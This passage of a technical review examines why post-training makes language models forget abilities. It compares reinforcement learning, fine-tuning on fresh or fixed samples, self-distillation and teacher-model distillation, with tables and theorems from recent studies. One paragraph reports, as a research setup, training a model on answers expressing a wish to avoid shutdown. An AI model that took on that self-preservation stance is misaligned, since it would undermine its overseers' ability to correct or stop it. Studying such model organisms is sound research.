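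The best evidence that distance causes the forgetting comes from experiments that changed the labels but kept the training method. In the toy task, the researchers could compute the correct labelling closest to the starting network's own predictions. If the network gives an image of a 6 a probability of 0.4 for "6", 0.2 for "8" and 0 for the other even digits, these labels would be "6" two thirds of the time and "8" one third. SFT on these oracle labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. In this setting, forgetting depended on the distribution the network learned and not on the algorithm. Nobody has run the equivalent test on a language model, because nobody can list all the correct responses to a prompt.

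### Why the model's own correct answers are the nearest targets

The theory builds on the minimum distance from the previous section. Of all sources that give only correct answers, the model's own answers, filtered for correctness, have the smallest KL divergence from the model. If a quarter of the model's samples pass the filter, this divergence is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats.

Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward repeats this filtering. Each step samples responses from the current model, keeps those that pass and moves the model towards them. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this process ends at the model with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model among those that are always correct, though they note that neural networks don't generally meet these conditions. Two of the conditions also conflict if taken literally, because the model must give every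 response some probability but must never answer wrongly. The result can therefore hold only as a limit.

Ordinary gradient steps also go only part of the way towards the filtered samples, which changes where training ends up. Suppose a prompt has two correct responses with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and a wrong one with 0.7. Filtering keeps the correct ones in a ratio of 2 to 1. But gradient steps raise each correct response's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the ratio grows. If training adjusts the logits directly in very small steps, the ratio is about 14 to 1 when accuracy reaches 99%. The reverse KL is then 1.35 nats, compared with a minimum of 1.14 for that accuracy. So reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model here, but doesn't find the closest solution.

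A further gap lies between the theorem and the law. The theorem concerns reverse KL, and the law concerns forward KL. Take a model that starts out correct a quarter of the time and then only shifts probability from wrong responses to correct ones:

| Accuracy after training | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.32 | 2.89 |
| 99.9% | 1.38 | 4.62 |
| 100% | 1.39 | infinite |

Forward KL averages over the starting model's responses, three quarters of which were wrong, so it keeps growing as those wrong responses become rarer. On a new task, it therefore partly measures how completely the model has stopped making its old mistakes. There is no obvious reason for this to harm unrelated abilities.

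### Data sampled once and data sampled again

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested whether SFT on a model's own correct answers causes as little forgetting as reinforcement learning, as it should if training on data close to the model's own output distribution were enough. They used four Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained each on following instructions, general knowledge questions or Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average drop in performance across the other tasks, plus competition mathematics and two safety datasets.

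The SFT targets were either correct answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters or self-outputs, for which the starting model answered each prompt five times and the researchers kept every correct answer. For the two smallest models, they also estimated forward KL from 100 examples per task. Each cell gives the drop on other tasks in points, then the KL:

| Model and task | Self-outputs | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
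|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

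Training on self-outputs caused severe forgetting in four of the six rows, and in three rows it caused more forgetting than training on the larger model's answers. This conflicts with the results of Wu and colleagues, whose models forgot little when trained on self-outputs. The learning rate may explain some of the difference. Chen and colleagues used 0.0001 for these two models, five times the rate in Wu and colleagues' main Python runs. A rate of 0.00001 reduced forgetting, but the model learned less of the task, even with five times as many passes over the data.

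On Countdown, training on self-outputs moved Qwen slightly further from the starting model than training on the larger model's answers did, even though the self-outputs were closer to its own output distribution. This is probably because the dataset is fixed. At the first update, correct samples from the starting model push it in the same direction as pass/fail reinforcement learning would. If new samples are drawn from the current model as it trains, the push fades as the model improves. Once nearly all its answers are correct, the filter removes almost nothing, and training on a model's own unfiltered samples has no effect on average. A fixed dataset keeps pushing the model towards the particular answers in it.

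To find out how fresh the samples need to be, the researchers had two Qwen models generate new answers at the start of every epoch (one pass over the training prompts). On instruction following and general knowledge, this roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers, with mild or no forgetting. SFT on responses saved from a reinforcement learning run also caused only slightly more forgetting than the run itself. These results are useful in practice because sampling once per epoch takes much less compute than sampling at every step.

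Other features of reinforcement learning mattered less. GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except when the Llama models trained on instructions. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare responses within a group, learned less than GRPO and forgot almost as little. On Countdown, it improved Llama 8B by only 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO and 25.5 for SFT on the larger model's answers. Neither REINFORCE nor GRPO caused any drop on the other tasks, while SFT caused a drop of 36.4 points. SFT also reduced the model's win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary conversation from 41.6% to zero, which suggests that the model had stopped writing conversational replies.

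### The argument from modes

These results contradict a common intuition about KL divergence, which predicts that reinforcement learning should lose old behaviour faster than SFT. SFT minimises KL(target||model), which becomes very large wherever the target distribution has probability and the model has almost none, so the model spreads over all the target's modes, or clusters of likely responses. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(model||target), where the target is the starting model reweighted towards high rewards. This allows the model to settle on one mode and drop the others, along with any old behaviour they contain.

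Chen and colleagues simulated SFT and reinforcement learning with one-dimensional bell curves, one representing old knowledge and another the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, SFT forgot less, as expected. By the time the model covered 90% of the new task's curve, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve and reinforcement learning had lost 0.70. They then gave the model two curves, one on the old knowledge and a spare one between it and the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the spare curve to the new task and left the other almost unchanged. SFT stretched the spare curve and drew probability away from the old one, losing 0.12 of the overlap.

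The argument therefore depends on the model already having some behaviour near the new task for training to shift. When the researchers put the new task further from the spare curve, models trained with reinforcement learning began to forget too. This fits the earlier result about new facts, which a model has almost no chance of producing by itself.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the simulation into theorems. Their model already has the right old distribution $p_o$ and the right new distribution $p_n$, and has to learn only what share $\beta$ of its probability to keep on the old one:

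$$q_\beta = \beta\,p_o + (1-\beta)\,p_n$$

If SFT uses only new data and the old and new distributions don't overlap, its loss contains the term $-\ln(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the old distribution's share of the model's output. This term is smallest at $\beta = 0$, so training removes the old behaviour completely even though the model represents it perfectly. Minimising KL(model||target) instead keeps $\beta$ at exactly the old distribution's share of the target.

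However, that target already includes the old behaviour, and the SFT data doesn't. When the researchers mixed a fraction $\lambda$ of old samples into the SFT data, SFT kept exactly a $\lambda$ share of the old behaviour. In this model, whether old behaviour survives depends much more on whether the training signal contains it than on the direction of the KL. Sampling from the current model automatically supplies some old behaviour.

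The theorems also bound how much training with reverse KL can distort the old distribution. For two bell curves $\delta$ standard deviations apart, the bound shrinks roughly as $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, which is 0.61 at a separation of 2 and 0.01 at a separation of 6. Behaviour far from the new task should therefore be nearly unaffected. However, the theorems do not test whether distance from the starting model predicts forgetting, and training can much more easily leave a bell curve with its own adjustable centre unchanged than an ability that shares its weights with everything else.

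### Where the law has failed

The table from Chen and colleagues can be used to test the law. GRPO had both the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every row, as the law predicts. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL caused more forgetting in only two of the six rows. KL values are also hard to compare across tasks. Llama had a KL of 70.6 on Countdown and no drop, while Qwen had a KL of 3.0 on knowledge questions and a drop of 14 points. Response length probably explains some of this, since KL values this large must be totals over whole responses. Across all 18 results, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for 27% of the variation in forgetting.

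Padmanabhan and colleagues ran a similar test in their experiments on teaching models from documents. For each model and document collection, they correlated the KL of six tuned versions with their losses in following instructions and in mathematics:

| Model | Documents | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
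| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these comes close. The researchers also measured KL per token on the training documents, so the prefixes were news reports and biomedical texts, not the model's responses. Their results show that this version of the measure is unreliable for this kind of training, but they are weak evidence against the original law.

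In a more informative experiment, they tried to limit the distance directly by adding a penalty on KL from the starting model to ordinary fine-tuning. With the penalty, instruction following held up better in three of the four models they tested on news, but in only one on biomedical documents. Qwen2.5-3B's mathematics score was 37.2 before training on news, and fell to 36.2 with the penalty and 23.9 without it, but the model learned less of the news with the penalty. If distance on the training text caused the forgetting, limiting it should have helped more consistently.

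Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the law measures distance on the wrong prompts. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent tasks in a row, including navigation and reading financial charts. They compared the average accuracy just after the model learned each task with the average at the end of the sequence:

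| Method | After each task | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |

Reinforcement learning still causes forgetting under these conditions, though about half as much as SFT. The KL penalty on prompts from the task being trained reduced forgetting further in this model, but Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit across the three model sizes they tried.

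They also prove a bound on forgetting. Let $D$ be the average KL per token between the model before and after training, KL(before||after), measured on prompts from an *old* task and along responses the earlier model wrote. Then the average reward on that task can change by at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards and $H$ the maximum number of tokens in a response. With a pass/fail reward and responses of up to 200 tokens, a $D$ of 0.0001 guarantees a loss of no more than 10 percentage points, while a $D$ of 0.01 guarantees nothing. The direction is the same as in the law, and only the prompts differ. A small KL on old prompts rules out serious forgetting there, but a large one needn't cause any, because the model may simply be giving equally good answers in other words.

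Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task's prompts because the list of a language model's earlier tasks is endless. This measure can predict forgetting only if changes on the new task carry over to earlier ones at a fairly constant rate. That is plausible when one model learns one task in different ways, as in their experiments, but much less plausible when the tasks vary.

### Fresh samples with a misleading teacher

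Training on text sampled from the current model can still move it far from the starting model. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, the model writes a response, and a copy of the model, called the teacher, reviews it with extra information such as a correct solution. Training moves the model towards the teacher's predictions at every token. The text is therefore on-policy, but the targets come from a model with a different prompt.

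The researchers trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. With a teacher whose weights stayed fixed, SDPO raised the score on a mathematics exam from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. With a teacher that gradually followed the model's changes, SDPO's scores fell to near zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

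Wang and colleagues explain this with the same theory as *RL's Razor*. They compare the teacher's distribution with the distribution nearest the starting model that has the same success rate. The teacher's extra distance from the starting model is the KL between the two distributions' next-token predictions, summed over all positions. It is zero only if the two distributions agree everywhere. A teacher that has seen a particular solution will favour its steps and layout, even when other responses would be just as correct. The argument that this extra distance leads to more forgetting relies on the law, so the theorem isn't evidence for the law. In the experiments, SDPO changed the model's weights and the content of its responses more than GRPO did, but the researchers don't report how well KL predicted the losses.

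Forgetting also varied across tasks, which one number for the whole model can't capture. After SDPO on a single subject, scores mostly improved on tasks very similar to that subject or very different from it, and dropped most on moderately similar tasks. Training on mathematics, for example, lowered the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 62.9% to 58.7%. The researchers suggest that moderately similar tasks are close enough for the training to affect them but too different to benefit.

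*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) describes two models that moved equally far from their starting model but forgot very different amounts. Nie deliberately damaged Qwen3-0.6B-Base by overtraining it with SFT on grade-school mathematics, then used the damaged model to teach a fresh copy of the starting model. The fresh copy began each response, the damaged model continued it, and the fresh copy learned from the continuation.

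| Model | Mathematics | Drift | Share of other scores kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.8% | | |
| Overtrained with SFT | 42.0% | 0.01093 | 83% |
| Student of the overtrained model | 46.6% | 0.01092 | 95% |

The student surpassed its teacher on mathematics and both other tests. Nie concludes that the choice of training prefixes matters, because correcting text the model would write itself disturbs it less than training it to imitate text it would never begin. The idea fits the results on fresh samples, but this experiment is weak support for it. The drift measure compares the words in the two models' responses and is not a KL divergence, so the match in drift doesn't contradict the law. The SFT run was also designed to do damage, with five passes at a high learning rate, and a gentler SFT run raised mathematics to 51.2% with no loss elsewhere. Using prefixes from the student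 was also not sufficient, since the student's mathematics score fell to 4% when the teacher supplied only its next-token predictions instead of a continuation.

### Where the relation holds

KL on the new task seems to predict which of two runs on the same task will forget more when their KLs differ greatly. In the results from Chen and colleagues, both kinds of SFT had at least seven times the KL of GRPO in every row, and both always forgot more. The two kinds of SFT differed from each other in KL by a factor of three at most, and the one with the larger KL forgot more only a third of the time. A developer can reasonably worry about a run with ten times the KL of another, but a difference of 50% means little.

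Even the large differences could have another explanation, because they coincide with the difference between training on fresh samples and training on a fixed dataset. The oracle labels are the clearest case in which distance predicted forgetting when the usual ranking of the methods did not, but that result comes from a three-layer network that classifies digits. For language models, the advice to keep sampling from the current model and filter for correctness is better supported, whether or not KL is the reason it works.

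The bound from Luo and colleagues also suggests a more direct check for developers who know what they want to preserve. They can collect a few hundred prompts from the model's existing uses, have the starting model answer them, and compute the forward KL on those answers after each stage of training. This requires no reference answers or grading, so it works for a tendency such as admitting mistakes as well as for arithmetic. A rise in KL would show that the model responds differently to those prompts, but someone would still have to read the new responses to find out whether they are worse.

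## Training on another model's text: perplexity or style

Perplexity and KL divergence measure how large a difference is, but not what it consists of. Two texts can be equally unlikely under the starting model and still train quite different habits. In a study posted on an online forum in May 2026, researchers investigated why SFT on another model's outputs often makes a model less capable. They tentatively concluded that this training pushes the model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning, and that high perplexity is not the main cause.

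### Where the losses appeared

Such studies call the model being trained the student and the model that wrote its targets the teacher. The teachers, which included Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, answered generic chat prompts from the Alpaca collection. The students, including Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek chat models, trained on those answers with LoRA. Each student then attempted 200 problems from each of four tests: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and a set of olympiad problems.

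Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly stayed steady. Mathematics scores fell a lot for some students and little for others, depending on the pair of models. An MMLU answer takes a single token, but a mathematics problem usually takes a long chain of reasoning, and within MATH-500 scores fell more on the harder problems. Removing the few simple mathematics problems from Alpaca made no difference, so the students had not just copied bad solutions.

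With 200 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is precise enough to establish the large losses but not to rank teachers with similar results. The size of the losses may also depend on the training settings, since Lin and colleagues recovered most of the general performance in their own experiments by lowering the learning rate.

### Weak teachers, surprising text and noisy weights

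Some teachers were worse at mathematics than their students, so those students may have got worse by imitating a weaker model. But Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. A line fitted to all the teacher-student pairs predicted a substantial drop in the student's score when the two were equally good. The teacher had to score about 13 points higher than the student for the line to predict no drop. Most of this relationship came from the Llama models, which were poor at mathematics and tended to make their students worse. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.389.

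The perplexity of a teacher's text under the student correlated only weakly with the loss. The researchers also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers that Llama 8B had continued. These lists had a higher perplexity than the chat replies, but training on them did much less damage.

This is good evidence against perplexity as a predictor, but weaker evidence against distance as one. Suppose teacher and student both pick every three-digit number with equal probability. Each number then has a surprisal of ln 900, or 6.8 nats, yet the KL divergence between the models is zero and training on the lists has no effect on average. Real lists are less uniform, but much of their surprisal probably comes from variety. The chat replies could well have been further from the student despite their lower perplexity. Estimating the KL divergence from Llama 8B, whose probabilities are available, would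 help settle this.

Surprisal predicted the damage better in an experiment that kept the content fixed. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on answers that expressed either concern for animals or a wish to avoid being shut down. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of every answer, and the model that rewrote the answers varied between runs. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B scored about 73% on the science test GPQA. It scored 67% to 69% after training on rewrites by itself or the larger Qwen3.6-27B, and 57% to 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Scores were lower when the rewrites had higher average surprisal under Qwen3.5-4B.

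That result doesn't show whether surprisal or style was responsible, because the writers differed in both. It also didn't hold on every test. On 400 mathematics problems, training on the student's own rewrites lowered performance about as much as training on GPT-4.1's, whereas the May study found the clearest damage in mathematics.

A third explanation is that off-model text produces noisy gradients, which damage the weights generally. To test this, the May study trained students on an equal mix of their own replies and the teacher's. The system prompt named mode A for the students' own replies and mode B for the teacher's. After training, the students did worse in mathematics under mode B but not under mode A. General damage to the weights would have lowered performance under both. The students had learned to respond differently depending on the label, and they kept their original ability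 under mode A.

### The case for an unfamiliar reasoning style

The researchers use "reasoning style" to mean a model's habits when it works through a problem, such as its phrases, order of steps, checks and notation. Qwen models, for example, write mathematics in LaTeX and markdown, and often use this formatting even in ordinary chat. They stopped doing so after being trained on Llama 8B's replies. The researchers suspect the change matters because reinforcement learning had trained these models to reason only in their own style.

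The best evidence for this comes from an experiment that did not change the model's weights. The researchers started the answers of a Qwen model trained on Llama's replies with text the Qwen model had written before that training. Its scores rose much faster than those of Llama models given the same openings. The comparison with Llama is necessary because an opening written by a model that is better at math contains part of the solution and would help any model.

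"Style" here may include length. If a teacher's chat replies are short, the student may learn to stop working on a problem sooner, which would hurt most on hard problems.

In another test, the researchers took two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a separate reasoning passage, trained them on a teacher's replies with reasoning turned off, and tested them with it on. The loss was smaller, as they expected, because training had not included the reasoning passage. But training a reasoning model on answers alone is not always safe. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes four such models whose explicit reasoning could largely disappear after this kind of training, even while their answers still looked sound.

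In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the role of style by dividing the writing between two models. The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the parts of the reasoning that solve a programming problem. The student, Qwen3-8B, wrote the connecting phrases, such as "Okay, let's see", and the final answer. Small classifiers determined where to switch between the models. The table compares this with other ways of dividing the work on the same questions. The first two tests are in programming and the third is in mathematics.

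| Training text | LiveCodeBench V5 | OJBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.1 | 18.8 | 76.7 |
| Student's own, best of five | 54.6 | 18.3 | 75.4 |
| Student's version of the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 14.2 | 72.0 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's answer | 47.9 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Student's reasoning, teacher's answer | 35.3 | 14.0 | 74.8 |
| All by the teacher | 41.3 | 8.7 | 76.9 |
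| Alternating | 62.9 | 25.4 | 80.4 |

Training on the alternating text improved the student considerably, although the teacher had written 78% of the tokens. This supports the style explanation, but the text may have been better as well as more familiar to the student. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, the alternating method scored 11 points higher on OJBench than the teacher alone, because the teacher often ran out of tokens.

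The two middle rows are harder to explain if the reasoning passage is what matters, because on LiveCodeBench, training on the teacher's final answers did more harm than training on its reasoning. A final answer in programming contains the code, so its form may matter more than the form of a mathematics answer.

The May study's remaining evidence comes from inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt already calls for the behaviour the developer doesn't want the model to learn. Here the prompt contained some of the teacher's answers, and the researchers removed it for the test. The loss shrank for Qwen 235B and DeepSeek V3.1, and shrank less for Llama 70B and Qwen 4B. A fake version of the prompt never helped. The result fits the style explanation and an explanation based on distance equally well, because having the teacher's writing in the prompt makes similar writing more probable,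 so its gradients are smaller.

### How deep the change went

Training on Llama 8B's replies had damaged the students, so the researchers trained them further on a few of the replies they had given to generic chat prompts before the damage. This usually restored most of their original performance in mathematics. A small set of chat replies can't teach a model to solve olympiad problems, so the ability must have survived in the weights.

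The researchers consider this their best evidence for the style explanation, but it is better evidence that the damage is shallow than of what caused it. Training a model on its own earlier replies moves it back towards its earlier distribution, which should help whether style or distance caused the harm.

It matters which model writes the replies. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 responses by Claude Opus, which lowered its GPQA score from about 70% to 48%. When they mixed in roughly 3,000 of the student's own answers to generic prompts from the start, it scored 69%. In a separate comparison using the same generic prompts, the score was 72% with the student's answers and 39% with Sonnet's. Extra generic data therefore didn't help by itself, though the second comparison rests on a single run.

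Much of that GPQA loss came from questions the student never finished. In one run that trained all the weights, the student gave a recognisable final answer about 71% of the time, down from about 98%, and a longer length limit would not have helped. A model that stops finishing its answers can lose many points without losing the underlying knowledge. But the student also did worse on the questions it did finish, so unfinished answers don't account for all of the loss.

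Some results in the May study also suggest deeper damage. The researchers gave a damaged Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The gap to the undamaged model narrowed but didn't close. Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems didn't consistently recover the losses. Most of the experiments used LoRA, but the researchers also trained all the weights of the students with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The Qwen models again recovered fully, but Llama 70B recovered only partly. It also got worse under both mode labels, perhaps because its own replies were hard to tell apart from Llama 8B's.

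### The model's own text in another voice

The researchers had each student answer chat prompts under a system prompt that told it to talk like a pirate, then trained it on those answers under a normal system prompt. The student wrote the text itself, so it wasn't off-model, but it was off-policy because the student would hardly ever have written it under the normal prompt. Training on it did little or no harm except on IFEval, where talking like a pirate breaks some of the instructions. This suggests that unfamiliar style alone doesn't explain the damage from training on another model's text.

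"Off-policy" is too broad a term for the text that did the damage, so De la Fuente and Conmy chose "off-model" instead. The student's rewrites of GPT-4.1's answers were also off-policy, yet training on them preserved more of the student's ability. A pirate's vocabulary probably changes the wording of an answer but not the order of its steps or how the model checks its work.

Training a model on its own text can still harm it if the text lacks a habit that the model relies on. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports an experiment in which four models trained on 800 of their own solutions, written with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. All four got worse on AIME 2024. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, and Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 16.7% to 3.3%, though the exam has only 30 problems, so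 these are drops of six and four problems. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) also links losses from self-distillation to missing expressions of doubt. Remarks such as "wait, let me check" may affect more than tone, because they may prompt the model to look for its mistakes.

Some off-model text does less harm than other off-model text, as the rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B showed, but text from the student's own model family does not always work better. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) kept the answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 but replaced its reasoning with reasoning that another model had generated in the style of Qwen, the student's family. The student's score on one programming test rose from 52.4% to 59.5%. When both the reasoning and the answers came from Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in that family, the student scored only 24.6%. Both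 results are weak evidence, because each comes from one run, scores swung by 30 points or more between checkpoints, and the paper advertises a service that sells such data.

### Filtering a teacher's reasoning token by token

*In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) gives surprising tokens a much larger role than the May study does. A teacher with 7 billion parameters proposed each token of a solution, and the student, Qwen3-0.6B, accepted it if it gave the token a probability of at least 1%. Otherwise the student sampled a token of its own. The researchers repeated this up to 16 times for each problem and kept a correct solution if there was one. For problems with no correct solution, they trained on only the first 128 tokens of a failed attempt.

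The scores below are averages over two AIME exams, GPQA and MATH-500:

| Training text | Full solutions | Tokens below 1% | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 25.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 1,000 | 6.70% | 20.64 |
| 7B teacher's solutions | 234 | 2.98% | 20.34 |
| Student's own solutions | 122 | 0.00% | 25.80 |
| Student proposes, teacher approves | 184 | 0.72% | 20.88 |
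| Teacher proposes, 0.3% threshold | 177 | 2.02% | 24.45 |
| Teacher proposes, 1% threshold | 180 | 0.09% | 27.21 |
| Teacher proposes, 10% threshold | 161 | 0.06% | 26.41 |

Kim and colleagues report a 20.5% loss from training on R1's solutions and a 4.9% gain from training on the filtered ones, both as relative changes. The student lost 5.3 points with R1's solutions and gained 1.3 points with the filtered ones. The gain on MATH-500 was four problems out of 500.

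More than half of the loss came from GPQA, where the student fell from 24.8% to 12.9%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the student must often have failed to answer at all. Long solutions can cause this. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long DeepSeek solutions got stuck repeating itself in over 60% of its wrong answers. Without GPQA, the loss from R1's solutions shrinks to 3.1 points, and the version in which the student proposes and the teacher approves shows no loss.

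Kim and colleagues call the share of tokens with probability below 1% the strongest predictor of failure. It separates the harmless texts from the harmful ones, but it doesn't rank the harmful ones by how much harm they do. Texts with shares of 0.72% and 6.70% led to nearly the same score, while one with 2.02% did much less harm.

They attribute the damage to steps that a small model can't represent, but their examples suggest that the cause is closer to style. The filtered and unfiltered solutions had similar logical steps, and many of the unlikely tokens were connecting words. At the 1% threshold, the filter replaced only 0.64% of the teacher's tokens, although 2.98% of the tokens in the teacher's unfiltered solutions fell below that threshold. A few early replacements may have been enough to move the rest of the teacher's solution closer to the student's style.

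The effect of the filtered text also depended on which student it was filtered for. Solutions filtered for the 0.6B model lowered Qwen3-1.7B's average from 39.3 to 34.8, while solutions filtered for Qwen3-1.7B itself raised it to 41.8. Kim and colleagues say that the text filtered for the 0.6B model consistently failed to help other models, but it raised Phi-4-Mini from 18.7 to 21.5, a bigger gain than the 0.6B model made. Llama 3.2 1B barely changed even when trained on solutions filtered for it.

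### Surprising tokens and surprising texts

The May study found that perplexity barely predicts damage, whereas Kim and colleagues and the earlier token-masking experiments improved results by removing unlikely tokens. These findings are compatible because a chat reply can have low perplexity and still contain a few unlikely tokens that set the teacher's style, while a list of numbers has high perplexity but no style of reasoning.

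Many of the least likely tokens seem to be stylistic. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that tokens with low probability under the student model often belong to the teacher's self-talk, such as "hmm" and "wait".

De la Fuente and Conmy also tested whether masking reduces the damage from off-model text. When they ignored the loss on the 5% of Claude's tokens that were least likely under Qwen3-32B, GPQA rose from 48% to 63%, which undid about 70% of the damage. When they trained all the weights, masking undid only about a third. So masking undoes at least some of the damage attributed to style, and it may work by excluding the tokens where the teacher's style differs most from the student's.

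Ye and colleagues found that training on unfamiliar facts made a model worse at recalling facts it had known well, even though the answers were too short to involve a style of reasoning. In the May study, knowledge scores held but mathematics suffered. Further training on a few of the model's own earlier replies to unrelated prompts could help show whether these are different kinds of damage. If the facts came back, that would suggest they too had only become harder to reach.

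## Why the most familiar text is not always the best to train on

Most of the remedies so far bring the targets closer to the starting model's own output. In the limiting case, the targets are the model's own unfiltered samples, and training on them has no effect on average. Text far from the model's output contains more for it to learn, but a small student may learn little of it. The best distance for learning a task should lie somewhere in between.

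Results from Yang and colleagues show this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on different teachers' solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems:

| Teacher | Average surprisal under the student | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 47.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 42.7 |

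The best student was trained on moderately predictable text. The teacher that wrote it didn't have the highest math score either, since Qwen3-8B scored 82.5 on the same tests and R1 scored 91.1.

### Choosing the most probable answer

Harada and colleagues found that low perplexity tends to go with larger gains. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, turned that idea into a selection rule called GRAPE: collect several answers to each prompt and train on the one with the highest probability under the student. They gathered correct answers from six larger models to about 80,800 prompts in programming, mathematics and logic, then trained four base models. These are averages over nine scores:

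| Training answers | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 32.7 | 36.8 | 20.3 | 45.1 |
| Strongest teacher only | 32.7 | 38.8 | 18.9 | 42.9 |
| Random, three times as many | 32.7 | 31.7 | 19.0 | 39.4 |
| Most probable (GRAPE) | 36.3 | 41.5 | 24.1 | 56.7 |

GRAPE did best for every student, and three times as much randomly chosen data didn't match it. Qwen's lead over the original dataset may be inflated, though, because two of its nine scores in that row are identical to the 3B Llama's, which suggests a copying error.

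The rule also worked on 350,400 prompts for which public datasets already contained several answers. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 30.8 with the least probable answers, 32.8 with random ones and 35.9 with the most probable. (The paper's table labels the row for the least probable answers "Highest", apparently by mistake.)

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 when trained this way, compared with 36.8 when trained on the original dataset, and the other two models they tried also did worse. They blame a loss of variety, though the new solutions may also have been worse than the originals.

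### Long solutions from several teachers

Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal is in the Steps*, tested the same rule on solutions of more than 12,000 tokens. It worked when all the solutions came from one teacher. They sorted QwQ-32B's solutions into thirds by average log-probability. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 35.3% to 38.2% after training on the most probable third, and fell from 35.3% to 32.0% after training on the least probable third.

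The rule failed in a comparison of three teachers. Qwen3-32B's solutions had the highest average probability but produced the worst students, while QwQ's produced the best. One reason is that long solutions repeat themselves. In one example, a model worked out the answer 177 and then restated it twice. The last digit had a probability of 16% the first time, 90% the second and over 99.9% the third. A repetitive solution can therefore have a high average probability even if every new step is hard for the student.

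The score that Just and colleagues propose, first called Local Naturalness and now local average log probability (LALP), hides most of the earlier text. It splits a solution into $P$ steps $s_1, \dots, s_P$ and gives the student only the prompt, the previous $k$ steps and the current step so far:

$$\mathrm{LALP}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{1}{|s_i|}\sum_{t}\ln p\big(s_{i,t} \mid x,\, s_{i-k},\dots,s_{i-1},\, s_{i,<t}\big)$$

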